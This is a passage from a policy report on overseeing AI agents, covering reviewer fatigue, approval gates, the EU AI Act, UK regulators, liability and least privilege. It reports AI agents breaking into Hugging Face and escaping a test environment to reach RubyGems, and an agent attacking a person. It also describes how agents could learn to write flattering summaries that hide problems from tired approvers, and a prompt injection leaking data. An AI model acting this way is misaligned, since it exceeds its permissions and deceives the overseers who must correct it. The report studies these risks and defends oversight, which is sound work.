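Developers disclose much more about subjects other than safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports 198 blanks among all 1,350 entries. If that count defines a blank in the same way as the count of safety entries, only 63 of the 1,110 entries on other subjects were blank, or about 6%. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a document that describes what a system can do and how its developer tested it. Of the 13 agents with what the researchers call "frontier levels" of autonomy, only four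 had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

A blank in the AI Agent Index doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, since a developer may keep its results private. The compilers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and four sent substantive comments. The index also rates browser agents at autonomy levels 4 to 5, with little chance for a user to intervene mid-task. Anyone can use these products, and they run with far less supervision than the banks and insurers in the British survey report requiring.

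### How far the data support "low risk"

Most of what agents do now is probably minor, such as reading, drafting and changing code that someone can test. Anthropic, which counted actions, and the British regulators, who questioned firms, both found few agents with broad power to do serious damage. But these findings are only partly reassuring, for several reasons.

Anthropic's risk score measures how bad a mistake could be but not how likely it is. A low average score is also a poor guide to total harm if a few actions cause most of the harm. Suppose an agent makes mistakes equally often in reversible and irreversible actions, and a mistake costs $1 if the action is reversible and $10,000 if it is not. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, they would account for almost 99% of the losses.

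Rating calls separately also misses dangerous combinations, such as a confidential read followed by an outside email.

The most serious incidents of 2026 would hardly appear in these data. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a hobbyist with no employer ran the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. The Anthropic sample also ended in early 2026, and the company expects agents to be used in riskier fields and with more autonomy.

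These figures are a fair argument against strict rules for every system that uses tools. But they don't show that the small share of agents with payment access or control of live databases is safe, and most of the argument for stricter rules is about those agents.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

Many companies answer concerns about autonomous agents by putting a "human in the loop", a person who checks the agent's work and can stop it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that doing this job damages the abilities people need for it. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, and Passi at the research organisation Data & Society. Their position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment.

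Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. A clerk who processes invoices all day learns what a normal bill from each supplier looks like. After a year of approving an agent's work, she may no longer notice that a familiar supplier has started charging twice as much.

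Agents add further problems, according to Mitchell and colleagues. They produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and they ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion if they see it before forming their own view.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains the agent on them, a tired clerk's quick approvals will reward whatever is easiest to approve. Over time the agent could learn to write confident summaries that are pleasant to skim and leave out the awkward parts. This is plausible and resembles chatbots' known tendency to flatter users, but the paper presents it as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened with approval gates.

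The evidence is uneven. Research on operators losing skill and attention is long established, but much of it concerns older forms of automation. Some of the newer evidence concerns chatbots, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with one. Writing an essay with a chatbot is a very different task from a clerk's job of approving payments. Studies of developers who supervise coding agents provide stronger evidence. These developers tend to trust an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

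Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person has to keep in mind. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents. Pilots and air traffic controllers do demanding supervisory work with training, shifts and rest breaks, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend much the same for people who oversee agents.

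They also doubt that better displays will be enough. Explanations can be wrong, and reading them takes the very attention that is running out.

### How often people catch mistakes

The longest record of people approving agents' work comes from code review, where a person examines a proposed change before a project accepts it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes from coding agents. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

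The researchers divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and just over a quarter became less so. The tenth of reviews done with the most experience had 22% fewer comments per review than the tenth done with the least.

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had probably grown used to approving. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved instead. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They argue that people who had learned to trust better code would approve more of it but still inspect it as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who carefully reads a flawless change has nothing to write.

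The study's comparison with code written by people is more useful. In the same projects, approvals of that code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But better agents would produce the same pattern, so the comparison fits both explanations. The later approval rate of 36.8% is also well short of automatic approval. Still, the study shows that approval rates change with experience, so a company shouldn't assume that a clerk will be as careful all year as she is in her first week.

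Laboratory studies can directly measure how well people detect faults, because the researchers know where the faults are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but they failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault, and some misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding faults varied a lot. An approver's confidence or a log full of activity is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the right thing.

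*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports similar problems in three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small errors with large effects when they read the usual list of the agent's steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' doubts about relying on displays alone.

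### Asking every time or setting rules

Yan's experiment was closer to the invoice agent's situation. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another left the decisions to a reviewing model, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

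People who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked excessive actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than the group that reviewed each action individually. This was because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when prompted. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Those figures also allow an estimate of the share of excessive actions each group blocked. At four rules per person, the 140 rules imply 35 people. They faced 245 excessive actions in total and blocked 97, or about 40%. The group that had to approve each action must then have blocked about 60%, and the reviewing model about 54%.

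People let roughly four in ten excessive actions through even though they had only 18 decisions to make, so fatigue can't explain much of the result. Some may have been glad of help they hadn't asked for, and nobody stood to lose real money. It's still a poor result for the simplest form of human oversight under easy conditions.

Approval prompts often don't tell people enough to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the user approved a prompt that gave little idea of what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action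 Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests alternatives to a conventional approval screen that omits the action's inputs, the relevant policy and the agent's earlier actions. A clerk using such a screen could not have spotted the changed limit in the 86,400 payment case.

These 290 reports can't be used to estimate how often approval fails, because they include only cases where something went wrong, but they do show why people give up on approval. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they monitored an agent depended partly on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or short of time they were. Heavy users have a lot of work to monitor. In a later report on Claude Code, Anthropic found that the average user spent 20 hours a week with it.

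### The cost of approving everything

Suppose a company runs 20 agents, each taking 200 actions a day, and a person needs 15 seconds to review an action. Reviewing all 4,000 actions takes about 16.7 hours a day, or about two people's full working days. If only 2% of actions need approval, the 80 reviews take 20 minutes.

A reviewer can read a prompt in fifteen seconds but can't compare an invoice with its purchase order in that time. At two minutes each, reviewing everything would take 133 hours a day, while 80 reviews would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. The main benefit of requiring fewer approvals may be that reviewers have time to check each one properly.

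How much protection this gives depends on two things:

**Share of harmful actions stopped = share that reach a reviewer × share the reviewer recognises**

The table below uses 60% for an alert reviewer, close to the rate in Yan's group that approved every action. The other percentages are invented, except the 2% that a random sample would catch.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Harmful actions that reach a reviewer | Share the reviewer recognises | Share stopped |
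|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything, alert reviewer | 4,000 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Approve everything, tired reviewer | 4,000 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Approve a well-chosen 2% | 80 | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Approve a random 2% | 80 | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |

If constant prompts wear reviewers down this much, reviewing only 2% of actions protects as well as requiring approval for every action, provided the 2% includes a third of the harmful ones. If reviewers stay alert, requiring approval for every action always protects better, and the only argument against it is cost.

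*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with simulated approvers. It assumes that each prompt in a session makes the next approval more likely, and finds that showing fewer prompts helps only if the important ones remain. On 97 ordinary tasks, its approval designs averaged 0.75 prompts per task and blocked nothing by mistake. The low number of prompts is encouraging, but simulated approvers can't show how real clerks would behave.

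The hard part is choosing the right 2% of actions for a person to approve. Irreversible actions are a sensible place to start. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, they would make up 32 of the 4,000 actions, leaving 48 of the 80 approvals for others, such as first payments to new suppliers. For an email, however, the approver would also have to know what confidential material the agent had read beforehand.

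Letting the agent choose which actions need approval would be unwise, since an agent that has misread a policy doesn't detect that it needs help. *Approve What, Exactly?* also warns against skipping approval because of an agent's claim about where a request came from. Yan's results suggest that ordinary users also choose poorly, because they tend to ask for a prompt about nearly everything. That leaves the company's own specialists, who know which mistakes would be expensive.

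Even a good choice leaves the reviewer with a dull job. If one action in 10,000 is out of scope, this company's agents will take one about every two and a half days. Someone who reviews 80 actions a day would see about 200 harmless requests for each bad one, assuming every bad one reaches a gate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests. If a reviewer misses them, the company can offer a break, other work or more training. Planted errors also give the reviewer something to find and let the company measure how well its gate works.

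### Whether a duty of human oversight becomes a formality

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems by people who can override them and stay alert to over-reliance. In an opinion article, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who these people should be or how to make the role work. A company could name an approver, send her 4,000 requests a day and log 4,000 approvals. The log would look like evidence of excellent oversight, even if she had no time to check each request properly. If a payment went wrong, the log would also show that she had approved it, so others could blame her.

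McClune cites a report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Checking was their whole job, so a clerk who checks AI output alongside other duties is unlikely to be more diligent.

At roundtables the Bank of England held with regulated firms in late 2025, participants said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. Anthropic goes further and argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It would focus instead on whether people are able to monitor the agent and intervene.

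Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, but the arithmetic supports it for agents that take thousands of actions a day. The argument is less convincing for agents that take few actions. In Yan's experiment, asking people about every action gave better protection than the rules they wrote for themselves. A company that makes ten large payments a day could reasonably have someone approve each one.

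The best reply to the charge that oversight is a formality is that a duty of oversight could require approval only for a company's most consequential actions. It could also require that the approver has enough time, sees the information needed to decide and can refuse without being punished for the delay. Mitchell and colleagues want something close to this. They would keep human oversight and separate the approver's job from that of anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

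The evidence for well-chosen approval gates is still thin, because it comes mostly from arithmetic, simulations and short experiments. None of these studies followed real clerks working at a few well-chosen gates for a year. In the meantime, a regulator could ask a company what share of planted errors its approvers caught last month. That share would be a better measure of how well approvers catch errors than a log of approvals, although a company could raise it by planting easy ones.

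## Legal analysis: whether existing law already covers agents

A regulator needs legal authority over an agent before it can ask a company what share of planted errors its approvers caught. The European Union's AI Act is the main test of whether existing law grants that authority. It regulates AI directly, but lawmakers finished most of it before agents came into wide use.

### How an agent falls under the AI Act

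The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents fit this definition, and the European Commission takes the same view.

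Fitting the definition brings few duties by itself. Most of the Act's demands apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift. Or its provider may intend it for one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education, access to essential services such as credit, and the administration of justice. (The Act uses "provider" for the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market.)

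The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life (Article 9) and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used.

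Apart from a two-person check on certain biometric matches, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve individual actions. A company could therefore comply with a few well-chosen approval gates and a reliable way to stop the agent. The duty to let people reverse an output fits a system that rejects loan applications better than one that sends payments, because a bank can reverse a rejection but nobody can reverse a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn.

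The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that most agents run on. Providers must document these models and inform the firms that build on them. The Act treats the most capable models as possible systemic risks, and their providers must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Providers that follow it always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must test models with tools and scaffolding attached, which is much closer to how an agent works than a test of single answers.

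In June 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, many of which would have applied from that August.

| Part of the AI Act | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the eight listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

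Until December 2027, then, nobody has to comply with Article 14, even for an agent that screens job applicants.

### Whether the invoice agent is high-risk

Paying suppliers is not one of the eight areas. An invoice agent that can send any sum to any account would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk duties, while software that ranks job applicants would have to meet them even if it can't make payments. This makes sense for a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but it means the Act's strictest duties don't depend on what an agent can access.

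If the manufacturer buys a general office agent to process invoices, the agent could count as high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the other documents suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Two agents with the same model and access to the payment service could therefore fall into different categories because their vendors described them differently.

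The manufacturer could also change the agent's risk category by using it for something else. If it had the agent check staff expense claims and use them to rate employees' honesty, that would probably be a high-risk employment use. Under the amended Article 25, the manufacturer would then become the provider, with a provider's duties. The vendor would have to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers should not adapt the agent for high-risk uses.

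### Where Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act falls short

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act applies to agents in principle, but they find that it doesn't adequately address five problems: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

On performance, they describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and let staff talk it into steep discounts. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Article 15 requires accuracy, but accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, and many of an agent's tasks have none. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must weigh efficiency against fairness.

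This criticism is weaker for the invoice agent, since a payment either matches the amount owed or it doesn't. Their doubts about consistency are more relevant to it, because assessors usually measure consistency as change in accuracy over time, which may not capture variation between runs of the same task.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The misread change notice in the 86,400 payment case arose partly from the deployer's files, which a vendor can't fix. The deployer also chooses the agent's permissions, yet Gardhouse and colleagues find that its only duties relevant to performance are logging and monitoring. The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, which partly meets what Mitchell and colleagues want for approvers.

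The Act addresses misuse mostly through duties on the providers of the most capable models. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and less well when harm builds up over a long sequence of innocent-looking steps. A short example of such a sequence is an agent reading confidential data and then sending an email to an outside recipient.

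On privacy, they worry that an agent moves personal data between settings where people have different expectations about its use. On equity, they find that the Act does too little about who benefits from agents and whether agents' decisions are fair. For example, if the invoice agent always pays large suppliers first, small ones may suffer. But EU law already entitles any supplier to interest on a late payment, whoever or whatever caused the delay, so the AI Act isn't suppliers' only protection.

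One criticism of the Act's oversight duties is that they assume someone will closely supervise agents, while companies buy agents so that people don't have to. This tension is real, but Article 14 leaves more room for oversight through limits and monitoring than the criticism implies.

### The same agent under other EU laws

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Maran, Gealy and Bisconti, 2026) instead treats agents as already regulated by the AI Act and many other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Cyber Resilience Act, the NIS2 directive on network security and the revised Product Liability Directive. The paper gives providers twelve compliance steps and a map that links an agent's actions to the laws they trigger.

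Such a map has no need for a separate legal category of agents, because each law applies when the agent does something that law covers. For the invoice agent, part of it might look like this:

| Event | Law it may trigger |
|---|---|
| The agent reads an email from a supplier's employee | GDPR |
| The agent writes to a supplier's clerk | The AI Act's rule that people should know when they are dealing with AI |
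| The vendor sells the agent as software to install | Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 |
| The manufacturer is large enough and in a listed industry | NIS2 |
| The agent pays the wrong account | None of these directly |

The last row matters most for the invoice agent. Several laws apply to it, but none in the table directly requires the manufacturer to cap the agent's payments or have a person approve them. Some would help indirectly. For example, the GDPR requires security suited to the risk, which would be a good reason to limit the agent's access to the mailbox.

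Banking rules help more with the payment itself. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the name on a transfer matches the account and warn the payer if it doesn't. The rule works the same way whether a clerk or an agent makes the transfer, but a warning that reaches only the agent may not do much good.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maran and colleagues mainly ask which laws a provider must obey, while Gardhouse and colleagues mainly ask whether obeying the AI Act would control the risks. A manufacturer could follow every step of a compliance plan and still give its agent dangerous access to the payment service.

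Both papers deal with systems that change after release. Reed and colleagues cite *AI Agents Under EU Law* for the term "runtime behavioural drift", a gradual shift in how an agent acts as its interactions accumulate. Under the Act, a provider has to reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned for the change in the first assessment. Drift is hard to plan for, and no single event marks when it becomes substantial.

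### Knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies to British financial and data protection rules as well as to the AI Act. Regulators hold a firm responsible on the assumption that it can foresee and control the risks of what it does. Agents make those risks harder to foresee because their behaviour is hard to predict, and harder to control because they act without waiting for anyone.

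Reed and colleagues argue that the firm can't avoid the problem by treating the agent as an employee or a machine, because legal responsibility for employees and machines also depends on what the firm could foresee and what precautions it took. They cite the FCA's Mills Review, which warned in 2026 that the regulator might be unable to identify who was responsible for an AI system's decisions.

The unpredictability of agents probably leaves a smaller gap in existing law than it seems to. In British negligence law, a defendant generally has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was badly burned by the explosion that followed. The House of Lords found the employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, a manufacturer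 can easily predict that an agent with access to a payment service will sometimes pay the wrong sum, even if it can't predict which invoice the agent will misread. It can also limit that access.

Reed and colleagues are more convincing about the supply chain. Even a developer may not know about a weakness in its own product, because the weakness may appear only when someone connects the model to particular tools. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but extend the rules to its suppliers, according to what each contributed, knew and could prevent.

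They also argue that supervision after the event doesn't manage these risks well. An agent that handles 200,000 invoices a year processes more than 16,000 a month, so a monthly audit could find a repeated error long after the money has gone. This is a good argument for continuous monitoring and limits set in advance, but existing law could require both without defining an agent.

### The Commission's view that its powers are enough

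The European Commission faced this question in September 2026, after several developers had reported that models broke into outside systems during tests. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), a spokesperson replied that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The Commission argues that providers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

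Since August, the EU's AI Office has been able to make providers restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawyers disagree about whether this power covers models still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around placing products on the market.

In the Hugging Face breach, most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. If the Commission is right, the duty to reduce risks could well have applied to that model during training. But withdrawing it from the market would change nothing, and recalling it is impossible because no customer has it.

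The Commission could still use its other powers, such as demanding information or imposing fines. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators should specify which measures they could require, perhaps including restrictions on a model's internet access until its provider has fixed a safety problem. Such restrictions would be far more useful than a recall for an incident during a test.

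The Commission's answer also concerns only the largest models. It doesn't help a supplier whose confidential prices an ordinary invoice agent has leaked.

### British regulators and Meta's Muse

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its regulators have to rely on general law. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026), a joint statement by its four member regulators, explains how existing frameworks apply to personal agents. Its central point, quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), is that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

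In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the regulators asked firms to approach them early and meet the relevant requirements before launch. Meta launched Muse in Britain eight days later, and three of the regulators responded the same day.

*Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers technology and social media companies as well as financial firms. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a business whose agent gives financial advice or provides payment services cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Regulated firms and their senior managers stay responsible even when they buy the agent from someone else.

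The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the consumer regulator, applies the same consumer law to agents as to any other product. The CMA (2026) reports that Meta changed its terms to make them fairer after several weeks of talks. The talks continued after the launch.

In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, holds Meta responsible for complying with data protection law. Meta has also agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting.

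The best evidence that these rules had an effect is that the British version of Muse, unlike the American one, can't see users' bank balances, investments or mortgages (Seers, *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*, Reuters). Meta wants to connect it to British banking services, but only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. Rules that never mention agents therefore seem to have kept this agent's permissions narrower in Britain than in America.

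The changed terms are a smaller achievement. Meta must now provide Muse with "reasonable skill and care", according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. British consumer law already implies almost exactly that standard in contracts for services, so the change mostly brought Meta's terms into line with customers' existing rights. It still helps customers who read the terms but don't know the law.

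Much of the arrangement depended on Meta's cooperation. The same article reports that the FCA suggested a test in the regulator's sandbox, where firms try out products under supervision, and Meta declined. Meta responded that it had engaged constructively with regulators. None of the three regulators had to approve Muse as a whole before its launch.

In an experiment in that sandbox days before the launch, an agent ordered nine small pizzas under an arrangement with Lloyds Bank that capped the agent's spending per transaction and per month. Muse pays by card, and a card number has no such built-in limit. Muse asks for approval before a purchase, but a customer who approves a wrong order may find it harder to dispute.

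The law firm Ashurst points out that a single payment agent could concern all four regulators at once, for example if it commits fraud using personal data on a streaming service. The regulators have shown that they can coordinate, but it is too early to tell from the Muse case whether they can prevent harm.

It is also mostly about consumers. If our manufacturer were British, consumer law would not protect it as a buyer of the agent, and it would not normally need the FCA's authorisation to pay its own bills. Data protection law would still apply to the mailbox. Existing rules therefore apply to the invoice agent too, but far fewer of them do.

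### Liability instead of rules in advance

Another approach is to let companies use agents as they like but hold those companies liable for harm the agents cause. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, supports this approach by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a prompt injection makes the invoice agent send a supplier's confidential prices to a rival, and the supplier sues the manufacturer in California. AB 316 bars the manufacturer from arguing in its defence that the agent acted on its own. The manufacturer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it couldn't have foreseen the attack, or that the vendor was partly to blame. The supplier still has to prove its case, because AB 316 doesn't create a new kind of liability.

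Even without AB 316, courts might well have rejected the excuse that an agent acted independently. The law is still useful because it prevents years of argument over the point. It applies to everyone from the developer to the user.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 when liability works better than safety rules. Liability has an advantage when companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, and it saves money because courts act only after harm occurs. The manufacturer knows more than any legislator about its own payment system. But liability works poorly when defendants can't afford to pay for the damage they cause or are unlikely to face a claim.

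Both weaknesses matter for agents. A small vendor with $2 million in assets has little financial reason to prevent a $50 million loss, because it can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would help, since the insurer would want to inspect the vendor's safeguards. Scott Shambaugh could hardly have sued the operator of the agent that attacked him while the operator remained anonymous, and a supplier whose prices leak may never learn of the leak.

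Liability law also doesn't cover every loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require the victim to prove negligence. But only natural persons can claim under it, mainly for injury, damage to property and lost data. If a company's agent pays the wrong account, the company can't claim under the directive and has to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may well cap the vendor's liability.

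Money is also a poor remedy for some harms. It can compensate a company for a mistaken payment, but it can't undo the disclosure of private messages.

### What happened with automated trading

Financial regulators have already had to decide whether fast, connected software needs its own rules. The best-known example of the risk is the Knight Capital loss mentioned earlier, which ordinary software caused.

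On 1 August 2012, Knight began using new trading software that a technician had installed on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated code that the firm had stopped using years before. Within 45 minutes, the system sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

A later order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shows that the failures were ordinary. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault, but nobody acted on them. The account that built up the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped orders when the account exceeded it.

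Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker has to control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The law had no gap here. Knight hadn't done what the rule required, and in 2013 the SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

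The EU's more detailed rules, which have applied since 2018, cover trading in which a computer decides such things as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human intervention. Firms must test their algorithms separately from live trading and introduce them under preset limits. They must also have real-time monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds, and a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Firms remain responsible for software they buy from others.

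These rules are the closest existing model for agents. Automation triggers them, but only within one activity, and they apply equally to a simple script and an advanced AI system. They rely on limits that the software can't exceed and on people who can stop it. They don't require a person to approve each order, which would be impossible at the speed the software operates.

The comparison works well for payments, because a payment has an amount, a recipient and a time, just as an order has a price and a size. A rule could require any system that pays without approval to have a cap per payment, a daily cap and a way to cancel all queued payments. The invoice agent would easily meet the last requirement because its payments wait in an evening queue.

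The approach used for trading algorithms works less well for agents that do many kinds of things. A limit on size would not have caught the post about Shambaugh, because its content caused the harm. Trading algorithms also reach the market through a few known connections, whereas an agent with a browser can reach most of the internet. And licensed firms with compliance departments run the algorithms, while anyone can set up an agent at home.

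A kill function helps only with actions that are still pending. Stock exchanges can sometimes cancel trades that are clearly mistaken, but nobody can undo the leak of a document. The trading rules are therefore a good precedent for strict duties on agents that make payments, but a weak one for a single code covering every agent.

### Gaps in law, guidance and enforcement

The incidents people often cite as proof of a gap in the law sometimes involve a clear law that nobody enforced, or an existing law whose application nobody has explained. Missing law, weak enforcement and unclear application need very different remedies.

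| Problem | Kind of gap |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's high-risk duties don't normally cover business payments | Law |
| Laws against hacking generally require intent | Law |
| AI tools that give only general financial information fall outside FCA rules | Law |
| The Commission's powers over unreleased models are uncertain | Guidance, or possibly law |
| Card protections may or may not cover purchases through an agent | Guidance |
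| Data protection law raises new questions about an agent's changing permissions | Guidance |
| OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 | Enforcement |

In Britain and the United States, the main hacking offences require someone to intend to get into a computer without permission. An agent has no intent in the legal sense, and the staff who ran OpenAI's tests didn't intend a break-in at Hugging Face. Prosecutors may therefore have no one to charge, although the victim could still sue for negligence.

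The third gap may need legislation too. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October that the boundary of regulation might eventually have to move, but said this was a question for Parliament and society. Legal 500 reports that he is not asking for new powers for now. The FCA is extending its rules on reporting major incidents to cover serious AI failures and near misses, so a regulator can sometimes do a good deal with its existing powers.

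Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, acknowledges that agents raise some novel questions about how the law applies. The ICO plans to publish its data protection guidance in spring 2027, when Muse will have been on sale for several months. The consumer group Which? has warned that shoppers can't yet be sure whether the usual protections for card payments apply when they buy through an AI platform.

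Enforcement may be the hardest of the three to improve. The AI Act divides responsibility between national authorities and the AI Office, and Gardhouse and colleagues expect this division to slow action against agents. Governments also struggle to hire people with the necessary technical skills. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers but needs more money, staff and political support.

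The unreported incident supports him. Soares says that OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and that OpenAI never submitted the report the Act required. A new law for agents would have made no difference, because OpenAI already had a duty to report.

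## Oversight measures proposed by researchers and developers

To judge whether a company took enough care with an agent, a regulator or court needs a standard to compare its conduct with. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed that the industry agree on one. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. Everyone involved can blame the others, because each could have done more to prevent the purchase. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the airline could have asked a person to confirm, and the user could have not given the agent access to their money.

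Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They suggest seven practices as a starting point: checking that the agent suits the task, restricting its actions and requiring approval for some, giving it cautious defaults, making its activity readable, monitoring it automatically, making its actions traceable, and keeping the ability to stop it. They warn that these practices are not enough even for the systems of 2023, and that none of them protects an agent from hijacking, which matters more now that agents read email from strangers.

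### Limits on reach

The oldest of these measures is least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. It is the principle that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Least privilege addresses integration by limiting the damage from a mistake, whatever its cause, but it does not make the agent more predictable.

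Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a script, because nobody knows in advance what the agent's job will require. The invoice agent found a supplier's credit note only because it could search the mailbox. Removing that permission would make the agent safer but cause it to reject more invoices. A reasonable compromise is to grant a permission for a single task and withdraw it afterwards, though someone then has to decide what each task needs.

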